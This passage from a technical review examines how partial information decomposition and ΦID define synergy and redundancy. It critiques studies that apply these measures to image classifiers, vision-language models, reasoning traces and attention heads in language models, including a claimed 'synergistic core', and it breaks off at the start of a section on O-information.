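Here Π(α) is the atom at α, and m(α) is the size of the smallest group of neurons in α. For example, m is 1 for {1}{23} and 2 for {12}{13}. C is the average number of neurons that one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the class. It is 1 if each piece can be obtained from a single neuron. With two neurons, C equals 1 plus the fraction of the information that is synergistic.

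In networks that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), C fell during training and was lower in later layers. The same happened with small photographs (CIFAR10), where it ended close to 1. Ehrlich and colleagues chose I_sx because it relies only on notions from probability theory, and they note that the idea works with any definition that covers many sources. The results need not carry over, though, as three simple codes show. The I_sx values are theirs, and the others follow from the definitions:

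| How binary neurons encode equally likely classes | I_sx | I_min | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes, one neuron for each | 1 | 1 | 1.84 |
| Four classes as two binary digits, two neurons for each digit | 1.21 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sixteen classes as four binary digits, one neuron for each | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The code with one neuron per class is the simplest of the three under I_sx and I_min, but under MMI it is more complex than the second code. Most of these networks have an output layer with one neuron for each of ten classes. For ten equally likely classes, this code has a complexity of 1 under I_sx and 4.43 under MMI. The third code has a complexity of 1 if each digit counts as unique to its neuron, as independent identity suggests.

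Complexity measured with I_sx also rises when a neuron varies for reasons unrelated to the class. If one neuron copies a binary label, C is 1 when a second neuron is constant but 1.415 when the second is an unrelated coin toss, because I_sx assigns synergy to that pair. Part of the decline in C during training might therefore come from neurons varying less within each class rather than from a simpler encoding of the classes. A comparison with I_min, which gives 1 in both cases, could test this.

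Ehrlich and colleagues made no such comparison, but they did compare C with an estimate of the number of dimensions that the activations occupy and with a similar measure by Kyle Reing and co-authors. Both of these measures tended to decline during training, but neither was consistently lower in later layers. The decline during training is therefore better supported than the ordering of the layers. Later analyses of networks used averages that can be calculated from the mutual informations without choosing a definition, which also makes larger layers manageable.

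### Images and questions

The vision-language study compared 26 models, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The sources were the image and the text, and the target was the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. The rank correlation between synergy and accuracy was 0.750 on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and 0.742 on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture. It was weaker on Reefknot (0.357), a second test of such errors, and on PMC-VQA (0.432), a set of medical questions on which models relied more on unique information from the text.

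The researchers varied how they averaged the vectors and how they treated uncertain answers, and the results barely changed. They did not vary the definition, but doing so would probably have made little difference to the main finding. Co-information is the same under every definition, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.757 on MMBench, −0.701 on POPE, −0.348 on Reefknot and −0.587 on PMC-VQA. These negative correlations mean that more accurate models tended to have more synergy relative to redundancy.

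The size of the synergy also depends fairly little on the choice of definition. The vision-language study reports that redundancy and the image's unique information are consistently small. Their sum is the information that the image provides alone, so the range of synergy values that different definitions allow must be narrow. The partial exception is POPE, where many models showed substantial redundancy.

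The image alone provides little information about the answer because the choice between options A and D depends on the question. Nearly everything the image contributes therefore counts as synergy, which is approximately I(image; answer | text). Models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image (a correlation of 0.809 on MMBench), but this check is less independent than it seems because both quantities measure how much the model's answers depend on the image. "Synergy" here means that the image affects the answer, and it reveals little about how the model combines the two inputs.

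Differences between models can still be informative. On MMBench, synergy was 1.112 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.167 for Gemma3-4B. The study also tracked synergy during the training of LLaVA-1.5, an older model, in two sizes. Synergy stayed low while the model learned to align image vectors with text vectors, and rose when the model learned to follow instructions about images. If the image's own information was small throughout, these comparisons would be much the same under MMI or I_dep.

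### Repeated steps in written reasoning

The study of written reasoning uses BROJA to detect steps that add nothing new. For each step it computes a repetition index:

index = R − η × max(unique information of the current step, synergy),

where η is a constant of at least 1. A positive index marks the step as repetitive. A single text provides only one observation, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each problem and its solution with different numbers, usually up to 50 times. They converted the earlier steps, the current step and the final answer into vectors, and sorted each into ten clusters.

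The researchers prove that a step has a positive index if it repeats earlier material and adds nothing except irrelevant text. This holds under every non-negative definition, because such a step gives no information beyond what the earlier steps gave.

Most real steps are less clear-cut. In one example, a model works out how many hours a man runs each week and then checks the result again. The study gives all four BROJA atoms for the last three steps, which is enough to calculate the index under other definitions. With η = 1.25, as in the study:

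| | Lowest admissible redundancy | BROJA | MMI | BROJA with 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Step 5 | −0.19 | 0.15 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Step 6 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Steps 5 and 6 are both repetitive under BROJA and under MMI. At the lowest admissible redundancy, step 5 is no longer repetitive and step 6 barely is. Doubling the number of clusters also makes step 5 non-repetitive, even under the same definition. The reasoning study describes the pattern as stable across cluster numbers because redundancy remains the largest atom, but a step counts as repetitive on the index only if redundancy exceeds the next largest atom by a quarter.

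This example used 1,000 variants. With 50 variants and ten clusters per variable, the probability table would have 1,000 cells but only 50 observations. Even if the steps and the answer were unrelated and all clusters equally common, about 60% of the observations would have a combination of source clusters that occurred only once. Each such combination would seem to determine the answer, so the estimated synergy would be too high.

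On a data set in which people had marked redundant steps, the index classified 61.9% of steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for similarity between vectors and 48.4% for a measure of information gain. The number of repetitive steps also correlated strongly with the length of the reasoning, at 0.91 for the model QwQ-32B on school mathematics problems. Some correlation would appear even if the index marked the same fraction of steps in every text, because longer texts tend to have more steps. For this result, the definition matters less than the study's use of the number of repetitive steps instead of their share, which it doesn't report.

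### Attention heads from one token to the next

Zhang and colleagues recorded the overall size of each attention head's output at every token a model generated, and applied ΦID to pairs of heads. A ΦID atom combines one of the four PID categories at the current token with one of the four at the next, which gives 16 atoms. The study used two of these atoms. The "composition" score is the information that is synergistic at both tokens, and the "preservation" score is the information that is redundant at both. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners and ranked heads by composition minus preservation.

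On ten school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's highest-ranked heads were mostly in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B, removing the highest-ranked heads first reduced accuracy the most, removing heads at random reduced it moderately, and removing the lowest-ranked first reduced it the least. Four other models showed the same pattern.

The scores are computed with MMI, and the joint target causes the problem that Varley described for unconnected systems. If two heads are independent and each one's output size has a correlation of 0.6 with its own size one token earlier, each head carries 0.322 bit about its own future, for a total of 0.644 bit. MMI gives these heads a composition score of 0.644 bit and a preservation score of zero. The other atoms, some of them negative, sum to zero. If the two heads were copies of each other, composition would be zero and preservation 0.322 bit.

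A high rank can therefore mean that a head's activity is steady over time and unlike that of other heads. If the definition assigned no redundancy to independent sources, each unrelated head's 0.322 bit would be unique information at both tokens, the composition score would be zero, and the order of the heads could change considerably.

The removal experiment is evidence that high-ranked heads are important, whatever the ranking measures. It doesn't show that they are important because they combine information. Removing heads that no other head duplicates would also hurt performance. The comparison with random heads also confounds score with layer, because high-ranked heads are concentrated in the middle layers. Comparing the effects of removing high-ranked and low-ranked heads within the same layer would separate the two.

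Zhang and colleagues also have evidence about the middle layers that does not use PID. They gave models patterns such as ABBA, spelled out in two sets of words that shared no words. They then trained a simple classifier on one set and tested it on the other. It recognised the patterns most accurately when it used what the middle layers added. This supports the view that middle layers represent abstract rules, and it does not depend on the composition scores.

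### "Synergy" as a name for other quantities

Some quantities in these studies resemble PID atoms or share their names without being atoms. Reing's measure, which Ehrlich and colleagues used for comparison, is the average information gained by observing one more neuron. For two sources, the gain from the second is

I(X1,X2;Y) − ½[I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y)] = S + ½(U1 + U2).

The second-order value can be computed without choosing a definition of partial information decomposition, but it includes half of the unique information. Two neurons that each hold a separate bit of the label have a second-order value of 1 bit, even with no synergy. For the code with one neuron for each of four classes, the average order is 1.84, the same as the complexity under MMI. This may help explain why Reing's measure stayed higher than C in the trained networks.

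The atoms in the vision-language study depart from PID in a different way. PID assumes one joint distribution of the sources and the target, but the study combines three runs of each model: one with both inputs, one with noise in place of the image, and one with noise in place of the text. The answer in the text-only run is a different variable from the answer in the normal run. In one example, a Gemma 3 model strongly favours Vermont when it has only the text, but correctly answers Massachusetts when it also has the image, a map. The study reports high unique information from the text and no synergy. But the text alone favours a different answer from the one the model finally gave, so this is not unique information about the final answer. The researchers acknowledge that their values depend on how they remove an input.

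A study's terms and symbols can also make it unclear which definition it used. Zhang and colleagues call their synergy atom "composition" and write their redundancy formula as I_min, the usual symbol for Williams and Beer's measure, but the formula is the one for MMI.

### Which findings can be compared

The five studies measured information about five different targets, so their percentages cannot be compared directly, even where the definition is the same. Proca and colleagues found that synergy rises when networks learn more varied tasks, and Ehrlich and colleagues found that complexity falls during training. These results are compatible because Proca and colleagues considered everything that one layer passes to the next, while Ehrlich and colleagues considered only information about the class of the image. A layer can pass on more separate pieces of information while each neuron becomes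 more informative about the class.

The two studies that used BROJA are also hard to combine. In one, synergy is nearly the whole effect of adding an image to a question. In the other, synergy depends on clusters of sentence vectors and on how well a language model rewrote the problem.

The two most similar studies are the one by Zhang and colleagues and the synergistic-core study, which both apply ΦID to pairs of attention heads. Agreement between their results would show that the pattern recurs in other models and tasks, but it would not test the definition, because both studies use MMI.

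## The claim that language models have a synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) claim in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* that trained language models develop a "synergistic core" in their middle layers, much like one that neuroscientists have described in the human brain, and that this core drives the models' behaviour. Their evidence that the core exists comes from ΦID scores, which depend on the definition of redundancy. They base the claim about behaviour on experiments in which they removed, disturbed or retrained the highest-scoring heads.

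### From generated text to a ranking of heads

At each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from the text so far. The researchers recorded the length (L2 norm) of this average, which gives one number per head per token. They used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories ranging from grammar correction to stories about moral dilemmas, and recorded 100 tokens of each answer. One of the models, DeepSeek V2 Lite, contains many small sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. For this model, they recorded the size of the experts' outputs instead of the heads' outputs.

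The rest of the method comes from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, a 2022 brain-imaging study by Andrea Luppi and colleagues:

1. Apply ΦID to every pair of heads, with the two output sizes at one token as sources and the two sizes at the next token as targets.
2. Keep two atoms: persistent synergy (S→S), which is synergistic at both tokens, and persistent redundancy (R→R), which is redundant at both.
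3. Average each atom over time and prompts, and then over all the pairs that include a given head.
4. Rank the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

The researchers averaged this difference of ranks within each layer and found that it was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late layers. They found this inverted U in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and among the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite. In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from different stages of training, the inverted U was absent at the earliest steps and formed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

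The score only compares heads with others in the same model. Its average over all heads is always zero, so some heads will look "redundant" even if every head has far more synergy than redundancy. The researchers also rescaled the curves to make models of different sizes comparable, which hides the size of the differences between layers. The Pythia result therefore shows that training changes the order of the layers, but not that it increases the amount of synergy.

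### Sixteen atoms for each pair

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) developed ΦID in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* because an ordinary PID of a time series shows where information comes from but not where it goes. In ΦID, U1→U1 is information that only the first unit holds at both times, and U1→R is information that only the first unit holds at first and both units hold later.

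Let X = (X1,X2) be the present state of two units and Y = (Y1,Y2) their next state. Finding the 16 atoms requires 16 numbers:

- Shannon's theory provides nine mutual informations: four between single units, I(Xi;Yj); four between a single unit and a pair; and I(X;Y).
- A redundancy function provides six more values. Three are the redundancy of X1 and X2 about Y1, about Y2 and about Y. The other three are the redundancy of Y1 and Y2 about X1, about X2 and about X.
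- The last number is R→R itself, which needs its own formula. The MMI version takes the smallest of the four values I(Xi;Yj).

Two unconnected bits that each keep their value show how much depends on the redundancy function. The natural description is that each bit stores 1 bit of information, so U1→U1 and U2→U2 are 1 bit each and all the other atoms are zero. I_ccs, for which Mediano and colleagues also give a ΦID version, produces exactly this result. MMI gives the following atoms, in bits, with the category at the first time in the rows and at the next time in the columns:

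| | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| U2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| S | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Persistent synergy alone is 2 bits, even though neither unit affects the other. The atoms still add up to the correct total of 2 bits because four negative atoms offset the excess. In a system that preserves only the parity of its two bits, persistent synergy is 1 bit under both definitions. MMI therefore ranks the unconnected pair above the parity system, whose future is predictable only from both bits together. I_ccs ranks them the other way round.

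The 2 bits come from the joint target. Under MMI, X1 and X2 have 1 bit of redundancy about Y, but none about Y1 and none about Y2 once Y1 is known. The target chain rule would require the redundancy about Y to equal the sum of the other two, and no definition that satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms can obey this rule in general. In an ordinary PID the mismatch may go unnoticed, because analysts usually compute redundancy about only one version of the target. ΦID uses the redundancy about the joint future and about each of its components in the same calculation, so the mismatch directly enters the persistent synergy. It enters twice because the calculation also runs backwards in time.

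### Which definition the study used

The Methods section of the synergistic-core study gives the formula for I_min, but the analysis much more likely used MMI. Riedl and Rosas describe it as ΦID "with MMI redundancy", and Rosas is an author of both papers. The study also cites a code repository whose Python version is documented in Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid's documentation!*. The entry for the main function, Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, lists MMI as the default redundancy measure and a Gaussian calculation as the default method. These defaults don't prove which options the researchers chose, but they are consistent with Riedl and Rosas's description.

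The difference between the two formulas matters here because the target is a pair, not a single number. For the two independent Gaussian heads in the previous section, MMI gives 0.644 bit of persistent synergy, while I_min gives 0.313 bit. The I_min value is lower because I_min uses the less informative head for each possible future state, and that head varies from state to state. Both are well above the zero that I_ccs gives.

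The study doesn't report results for a second redundancy function. Riedl and Rosas note that it found the pattern in both attention heads and experts, which tests the choice of unit, but both analyses used the same definition. By contrast, Mediano and colleagues had earlier analysed heartbeat and breathing recordings and a simulated brain with I_ccs, and found the same results with MMI. Those results concerned information transfer and overall integration, so they don't show whether a ranking of heads by persistent synergy would also hold with both functions.

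### Why subtracting redundancy does not remove the problem

In a two-source PID, redundancy minus synergy (R − S) equals the co-information, which is the same under every definition. The synergistic-core score subtracts redundancy from synergy, but it differs from the co-information in two ways, and each makes it depend on the definition.

The first is the use of ranks. Suppose that three heads have the following average values in an ordinary PID, in bits. The second definition gives head A 0.2 bit less redundancy and synergy than the first does, and agrees with it on heads B and C. Rank 3 is the highest, and the score is the synergy rank minus the redundancy rank:

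| Head | R − S, both definitions | R and S, first definition | Score | R and S, second definition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 and 0.30 | +2 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.23 and 0.28 | +1 | 0.23 and 0.28 | 0 |
| C | +0.20 | 0.30 and 0.10 | −1 | 0.30 and 0.10 | −2 |

Head B is the most synergistic under the first definition and head A under the second, even though each head's R − S is the same under both. Ranking the heads by R − S would put A first under either definition.

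Subtracting the atoms themselves instead of their ranks would avoid this problem, but the result would still depend on the definition. In ΦID, the difference between the two atoms is

S→S − R→R = I(X;Y) − Σ I(X;Yj) − Σ I(Xi;Y) + Σ I(Xi;Yj)
 + Red(X1,X2;Y) + Red(Y1,Y2;X) − Σ Red(X1,X2;Yj) − Σ Red(Y1,Y2;Xi),

where Red is the redundancy function and the sums run over the two units. The formula for R→R cancels, so the difference doesn't depend on that choice. The six ordinary redundancies remain, however, and they vary with the definition. For the two unconnected bits, the difference is 2 bits under MMI and zero under I_ccs.

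This affects how to interpret the whole ranking. Suppose that the heads in a model were independent, and that head i's output size had aᵢ bits of information about its own next value. MMI would give each pair a persistent synergy of twice the smaller value, 2 min(aᵢ, aⱼ), and no persistent redundancy. A head's average over its partners never falls as aᵢ rises, so the "synergy" ranking would follow how well each head's output size predicts its own value one token later.

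Real heads are not independent, so this can't be the full explanation of the inverted U. But it suggests that middle-layer heads may score higher because their output sizes are steadier than those of other heads, or because they are less similar to each other. Even a slow drift in output size during an answer would make a head more predictable and could raise its score. Training could change these properties too, so the absence of the pattern in the early Pythia snapshots doesn't show which explanation is right.

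The same formula affects the comparison with the brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated the pairwise scores as link strengths in a network. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning that short, strong paths connect most heads, while the redundancy network had higher modularity, meaning that it divides more clearly into groups. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the brain. But if synergy links have strength 2 min(aᵢ, aⱼ), every predictable head is strongly linked to every other predictable head, with no separate groups. Persistent redundancy under MMI requires the heads to carry information about each other, so the strongest redundancy links will fall within groups of similar heads. The contrast could therefore arise in any system made up of such groups, and finding it in both brains and language models is weaker evidence of a shared principle than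 it seems.

A further limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the scores use the length of each head's output vector and ignore its direction, which carries most of what the head passes on. Two heads could send closely related content while their output lengths vary independently, or unrelated content while the lengths rise and fall together. Even under an ideal definition, the scores would describe how the output lengths vary, and only indirectly how the heads combine information.

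### Removing and disturbing heads

The interventions use the ranking but don't otherwise depend on the definition. In the first, the researchers removed heads or experts one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared the model's next-token predictions with those of the intact model. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Both models received the text that the intact model had written, so an early change in wording could not accumulate. For comparison, the researchers also removed units in random order, five times. In all four models tested, removing the highest-ranked units first changed the predictions more than random removal did.

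The second intervention used MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The researchers added random noise to the weights of the 25% of heads ranked highest for synergy, the most redundant heads, or randomly chosen heads. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones.

These results show that the ranking finds heads that matter to the model's output. This is useful, for example, when deciding which heads to keep in a compressed model. The results don't show why the heads matter, since removing any useful head without a duplicate would also harm the output.

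Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the small effect of disturbing redundant heads to the robustness that redundancy provides. But redundancy protects a system only if a copy survives, and two heads that duplicate each other both tend to receive high redundancy scores, so the experiment is likely to disturb both. The small effect might instead mean that these heads contribute little to solving mathematics problems.

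Riedl and Rosas go further and call the core "causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration". If that is right, disturbing the core should do more damage on a task that requires a model to combine pieces of information than on an equally difficult task that doesn't. The study didn't make this comparison, since it tested accuracy only on MATH. It suggests that earlier researchers could remove middle layers with little loss of performance because their benchmarks required little integration, but it didn't test this explanation.

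### Training only some of the heads

The researchers also trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while updating only half of its heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They used both supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and receives rewards. They ran each version five times.

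Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic heads gave higher accuracy on MATH than training random heads (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or redundant heads (5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. Under supervised training, the three groups did not differ significantly.

A small gain in accuracy can produce a large g if repeated runs of the same training procedure differ very little. With five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, so the advantage over random heads is only just significant. The advantage over redundant heads is much clearer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the redundant heads are a poor choice for this kind of training than that the synergistic heads are an especially good one.

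For each reinforcement-learning run, the researchers chose the best of several late checkpoints using the same benchmark on which they reported accuracy. This raises the reported accuracy of all three groups and favours any group whose accuracy fluctuates more.

They explain the contrast between the two training methods by proposing that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs synergy, while supervised training promotes memorisation, which can take place anywhere in the network. However, supervised training used OpenMathInstruct-2, a large collection of worked solutions, while reinforcement learning used the MATH training problems, so the contrast could come from the data. The contrast is also not a reason to favour synergy as the explanation over other properties that distinguish the two groups of heads, such as their position in the network.

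### The missing controls

Four more rankings would help show whether synergy explains the results. The researchers could calculate all four from the kind of recordings they already made, then repeat the interventions with each one.

| Alternative ranking | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Total information that a head and its partners carry about their next state | High-ranked heads matter because their activity is more predictable |
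| Average output size | Removing a head with a larger output changes the model more |
| The original score, compared only within each layer | Middle layers matter more, whatever their heads do |
| Persistent synergy under a definition that satisfies independent identity, such as I_ccs | MMI gives unrelated heads high synergy scores |

Layer is the most obvious confounding factor, as it was in the other study of attention heads. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimated the importance of each head in TinyLlama, a small model with 22 layers, on 500 school mathematics problems. It used pairs of heads to approximate each head's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the groups of heads it could join. The heads with the highest estimates were mostly in layers 8 to 16. If the same is true of the models in the synergistic-core study, any ranking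 that favours the middle layers would do better than chance, even one based only on layer number.

Output size is a less direct confounding factor. Multiplying all of a head's outputs by a nonzero constant doesn't change its mutual information with anything, so heads with large outputs don't automatically get higher synergy scores. Output size and synergy could still be correlated in trained models, and the study doesn't report whether they are.

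The fourth control tests whether the results depend on the definition. If the inverted U and the effects of the interventions persisted under I_ccs, MMI's treatment of unrelated heads could not be their cause. If the inverted U disappeared but the original ranking still identified important heads, the ranking would still be useful, but "synergistic" would be the wrong name for what it measures.

Another way to test whether heads cooperate is to intervene on them in combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) does this for ten heads in GPT-2, an early language model, on a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It measures performance with each of the 1,024 subsets of these heads active, replacing the outputs of the rest with their averages. Three heads had almost no effect when removed individually but contributed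 substantially in pairs. The synergy here is an effect on performance, not a ΦID atom. But it shows that some heads depend on each other, which the synergistic-core experiments can't show because they compare only the total damage from removing or disturbing large groups. Testing every subset is impossible with hundreds of heads, but testing selected pairs of high-ranked heads from the same layer is feasible.

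## Checking a claim without settling on one definition

Some statements about synergy hold under every non-negative definition of PID, and researchers can check them using only mutual informations. With two sources, the co-information C guarantees a minimum amount of either synergy or redundancy, depending on its sign. With many sources, some averages over the atoms have the same value under every definition. A researcher who needs more has to choose a definition that suits the question.

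### Guarantees from the co-information

If C is −0.20 bit, synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.20 bit. Under a non-negative definition, redundancy is at least zero, so synergy must be at least 0.20 bit. If C is +0.20 bit, redundancy must be at least 0.20 bit by the same reasoning. Van Santen and colleagues call these minimum amounts net synergy and net redundancy.

C is zero whenever redundancy and synergy are equal, so a zero doesn't show that either is absent. Swapping the target with a source also leaves C unchanged, so net synergy among three attention heads doesn't show which of them, if any, depends on the other two.

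Net synergy can arise from suppression, an ordinary statistical effect in which holding one source fixed strengthens the correlation between the other source and the target. Van Santen and colleagues show that, for three Gaussian variables, C is negative exactly when this happens. Suppression can occur when two sources partly cancel each other. Among systems with randomly drawn correlation matrices, 62% had net synergy.

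The guarantees disappear if atoms can be negative. C then fixes only the difference between redundancy and synergy, and both can be lower than the guaranteed amounts. For XOR, C is −1 bit, so every non-negative definition gives at least 1 bit of synergy. I_sx, which allows negative atoms, gives 0.415 bit of synergy because its redundancy is −0.585 bit. Under such a definition, synergy still exceeds redundancy by 1 bit, but it may be less than 1 bit.

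### Two pairs of heads that change order

The admissible range also shows whether a comparison between two systems depends on the definition. Suppose that a researcher measures how much two pairs of attention heads reveal about some target. The numbers here are invented, in bits:

| | Each head alone | Both heads | C | Range of R | Range of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
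| Pair B | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.35 |

MMI uses the upper end of each range, which gives pair A more synergy than pair B (0.50 bit against 0.35). The lowest admissible redundancy reverses the order, with 0.20 bit for pair A and 0.30 bit for pair B. If a definition placed both pairs the same fraction of the way up their ranges, the order would change at 40%, where both have 0.32 bit.

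Established definitions disagree in this way too. If the heads and the target are Gaussian and the target is a single number, I_min and BROJA agree with MMI and rank pair A first. I_dep ranks pair B first, because it gives pair B 0.303 bit of synergy and pair A 0.289. The heads in pair A would be almost uncorrelated, while those in pair B would have a correlation of −0.69 and partly cancel each other.

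Suppose the synergy of pair A lies between a lower limit L_A and an upper limit H_A, and that of pair B between L_B and H_B. The difference in synergy, S_A − S_B, can then be anything from L_A − H_B to H_A − L_B. Pair A therefore has more synergy under every non-negative definition only if L_A is greater than H_B, and pair B only if L_B is greater than H_A. If the two ranges overlap, the PID equations allow either order, because they constrain each pair separately.

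A researcher who accepts a further assumption can use narrower ranges. For example, any non-negative definition that depends only on the source-target marginals gives a value between those of BROJA and MMI, so the researcher only needs to compare the intervals between those two values.

The comparison also depends on whether synergy is measured in bits or as a share of the total information. Synergy makes up between 25% and 63% of the total for pair A and between 75% and 88% for pair B. These ranges do not overlap, so pair B has the larger share of synergy under every non-negative definition, although it remains unsettled which pair has more synergy in bits.

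The same test works for a head's average synergy over many partners, because the limits on that average are the averages of the pairwise limits. With hundreds of heads, many of these ranges may overlap, in which case the safe result is a partial ranking that leaves some heads unordered. Sampling error makes each limit uncertain, so ranking one head above another also requires a gap between their ranges larger than that error could explain.

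### Larger groups of sources

The guarantees extend to larger systems if we treat a group of sources as a single source. For any two groups with no source in common, the co-information sets a minimum for the redundancy or synergy between them. The choice of groups matters, as an example from Van Santen and colleagues shows. Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, with X1 = (a,b), X2 = a, X3 = c and Y = (a, b XOR c).

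| Compared with X1 | C, in bits | Guarantee from this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| X2 | +1 | at least 1 bit of redundancy |
| X3 | −1 | at least 1 bit of synergy |
| X2 and X3 merged | 0 | none |

Comparing X1 only with the other two sources merged would miss both effects. But with non-negative atoms, X1 has at least as much redundancy with a group as with any one member of it. X1 therefore has at least 1 bit of redundancy with the merged pair and, because C is zero, at least 1 bit of synergy too.

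Adding partners one at a time can also fail. If the target is the parity of three independent bits, neither partner alone makes X1 informative, so the search stops before trying both together. Six sources form 301 pairs of disjoint groups, so nobody can test every combination in a network with hundreds of heads. A guarantee found in a limited search is still valid, but finding none is weak evidence that synergy is absent.

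The minimum values for different pairs may also be incompatible. In the XOR copy, where each source is the XOR of the other two and the target is all three, every pair of sources has a C of zero. Any one pair can have zero redundancy, but if no atom is negative, the three pairs must have at least 1 bit of redundancy in total. In random three-source systems, Van Santen and colleagues found that the minimum values could not all hold at once in 21% to 79% of cases, depending on the type of distribution. So the minimum values are useful for checking claims, but they do not always form a decomposition.

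Merging sources can also produce a result by construction. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (Hourican et al., 2026) compressed all the other symptoms into one context variable and used MMI as its main definition. Under MMI, a symptom has no unique information whenever the context is at least as informative. Van Santen and colleagues point out that this rule predicts the study's finding of almost no unique information.

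### Average redundancy and vulnerability

*Shannon invariants* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) defines two averages over all the atoms that can be calculated for a whole layer of neurons without knowing any individual atom. A later version of the paper calls these averages Shannon observables.

An atom's degree of redundancy is the number of sources that provide it on their own. Its degree of vulnerability is the number of sources whose loss alone would make it unavailable. For example, information available from X1 alone, or from X2 and X3 jointly, has a redundancy of 1 and a vulnerability of 0. Information that requires both X1 and X2 has a redundancy of 0 and a vulnerability of 2.

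The averages weight each atom by its share of the total information:

r̄ = Σ I(Xi;Y) / I(X1,...,Xn;Y)

v̄ = Σ I(Xi;Y | all other sources) / I(X1,...,Xn;Y)

The first formula works because I(Xi;Y) contains every atom available from Xi alone. Adding these terms counts each atom once for every source that provides it, and the number of such sources is the atom's degree of redundancy. In the second formula, each conditional term contains exactly the atoms that are unavailable without Xi, so the sum counts each atom once for every source it depends on. This reasoning uses only the PID equations, so it also holds when atoms are negative.

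With two sources, r̄ and v̄ always add up to 2, so the second average contains nothing new. With three they can vary separately:

| System | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| The target is the parity of three independent bits | 0 | 3 |
| All three sources are copies of the target | 3 | 0 |
| The target consists of three independent bits, one in each source | 1 | 1 |
| XOR copy | 1.5 | 0 |

If atoms are non-negative, an r̄ below 1 proves there is some synergy, and an r̄ above 1 proves that at least two individual sources provide some of the same information. For the XOR copy, independent identity rules out the second conclusion. Anyone who insists on independent identity therefore has to accept negative atoms, and then the inference from r̄ no longer works.

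Gutknecht and colleagues applied the averages to a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers, three of which had five neurons each. Every neuron had eight possible activation levels. They treated the training images as the whole population, which avoids sampling error but limits the results to how the network encodes those images. Redundancy about the correct digit rose sharply at the start of training, and vulnerability fell over the course of training. At the end, the second and third of the five-neuron layers had higher redundancy and lower vulnerability than the first.

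Ehrlich and colleagues found that representational complexity falls towards 1, but that value doesn't show whether one neuron or several provide each piece of information. The rise in r̄ suggests that several do.

In the later version's experiments, a neuron's vulnerability predicted how much accuracy the classifier lost when the researchers removed that neuron. Dropout reduced vulnerability and made the networks more resistant to the removal of neurons. Vulnerability is a more direct measure here than the average pairwise synergy that Proca and colleagues used, because it takes the whole layer into account. However, it measures whether the information is still present in the other neurons, not whether the network's later layers can use it.

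The second network was a convolutional autoencoder, which the paper's introduction calls variational. It compressed photographs of faces through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructed them. The target was the input image. Redundancy was higher in the decoder layers than in encoder layers of the same size. Among bottlenecks of 12 to 20 neurons, larger ones had higher redundancy and ended with lower vulnerability.

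With a bottleneck of 128 neurons, vulnerability was zero in every layer. This may be weak evidence about what the network learned. If every training image produces a different pattern of activations even when one neuron is missing, the remaining neurons identify the image and vulnerability has to be zero. A wide layer can easily meet this condition on a finite set of images.

The averages can also hide differences within a system. Gutknecht and colleagues describe a two-bit target in which one bit is the XOR of X1 and X2, while X3 and X4 are both copies of the other bit. Both averages are 1, as they would be if every source held its own separate bit. Calculated for each pair, however, r̄ is 0 and v̄ is 2 for X1 and X2, and the reverse for X3 and X4. This only helps if the researcher knows which subsets to examine. Even then, only a definition of PID can distinguish the two-bit copy from the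 system with a shared bit and an XOR, because the two systems have the same mutual informations and therefore the same averages, all equal to 1.

### Other measures built from Shannon quantities

The redundancy-synergy index, long used in neuroscience, subtracts the total information from the sum of the individual informations:

RSI = Σ I(Xi;Y) − I(X1,...,Xn;Y) = (r̄ − 1) I(X1,...,Xn;Y).

With two sources, this quantity equals C. With more, it counts information k − 1 times if k sources each provide it, and subtracts information that no single source provides. It is −1 bit when the target is the parity of three source bits and +2 bits when three sources each copy the target bit, while interaction information has the same value in both cases. The k − 1 weighting makes the size of the quantity hard to interpret, because one bit copied by many sources can outweigh several bits of synergy.

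O-information has no target. For n variables X1, ..., Xn it is

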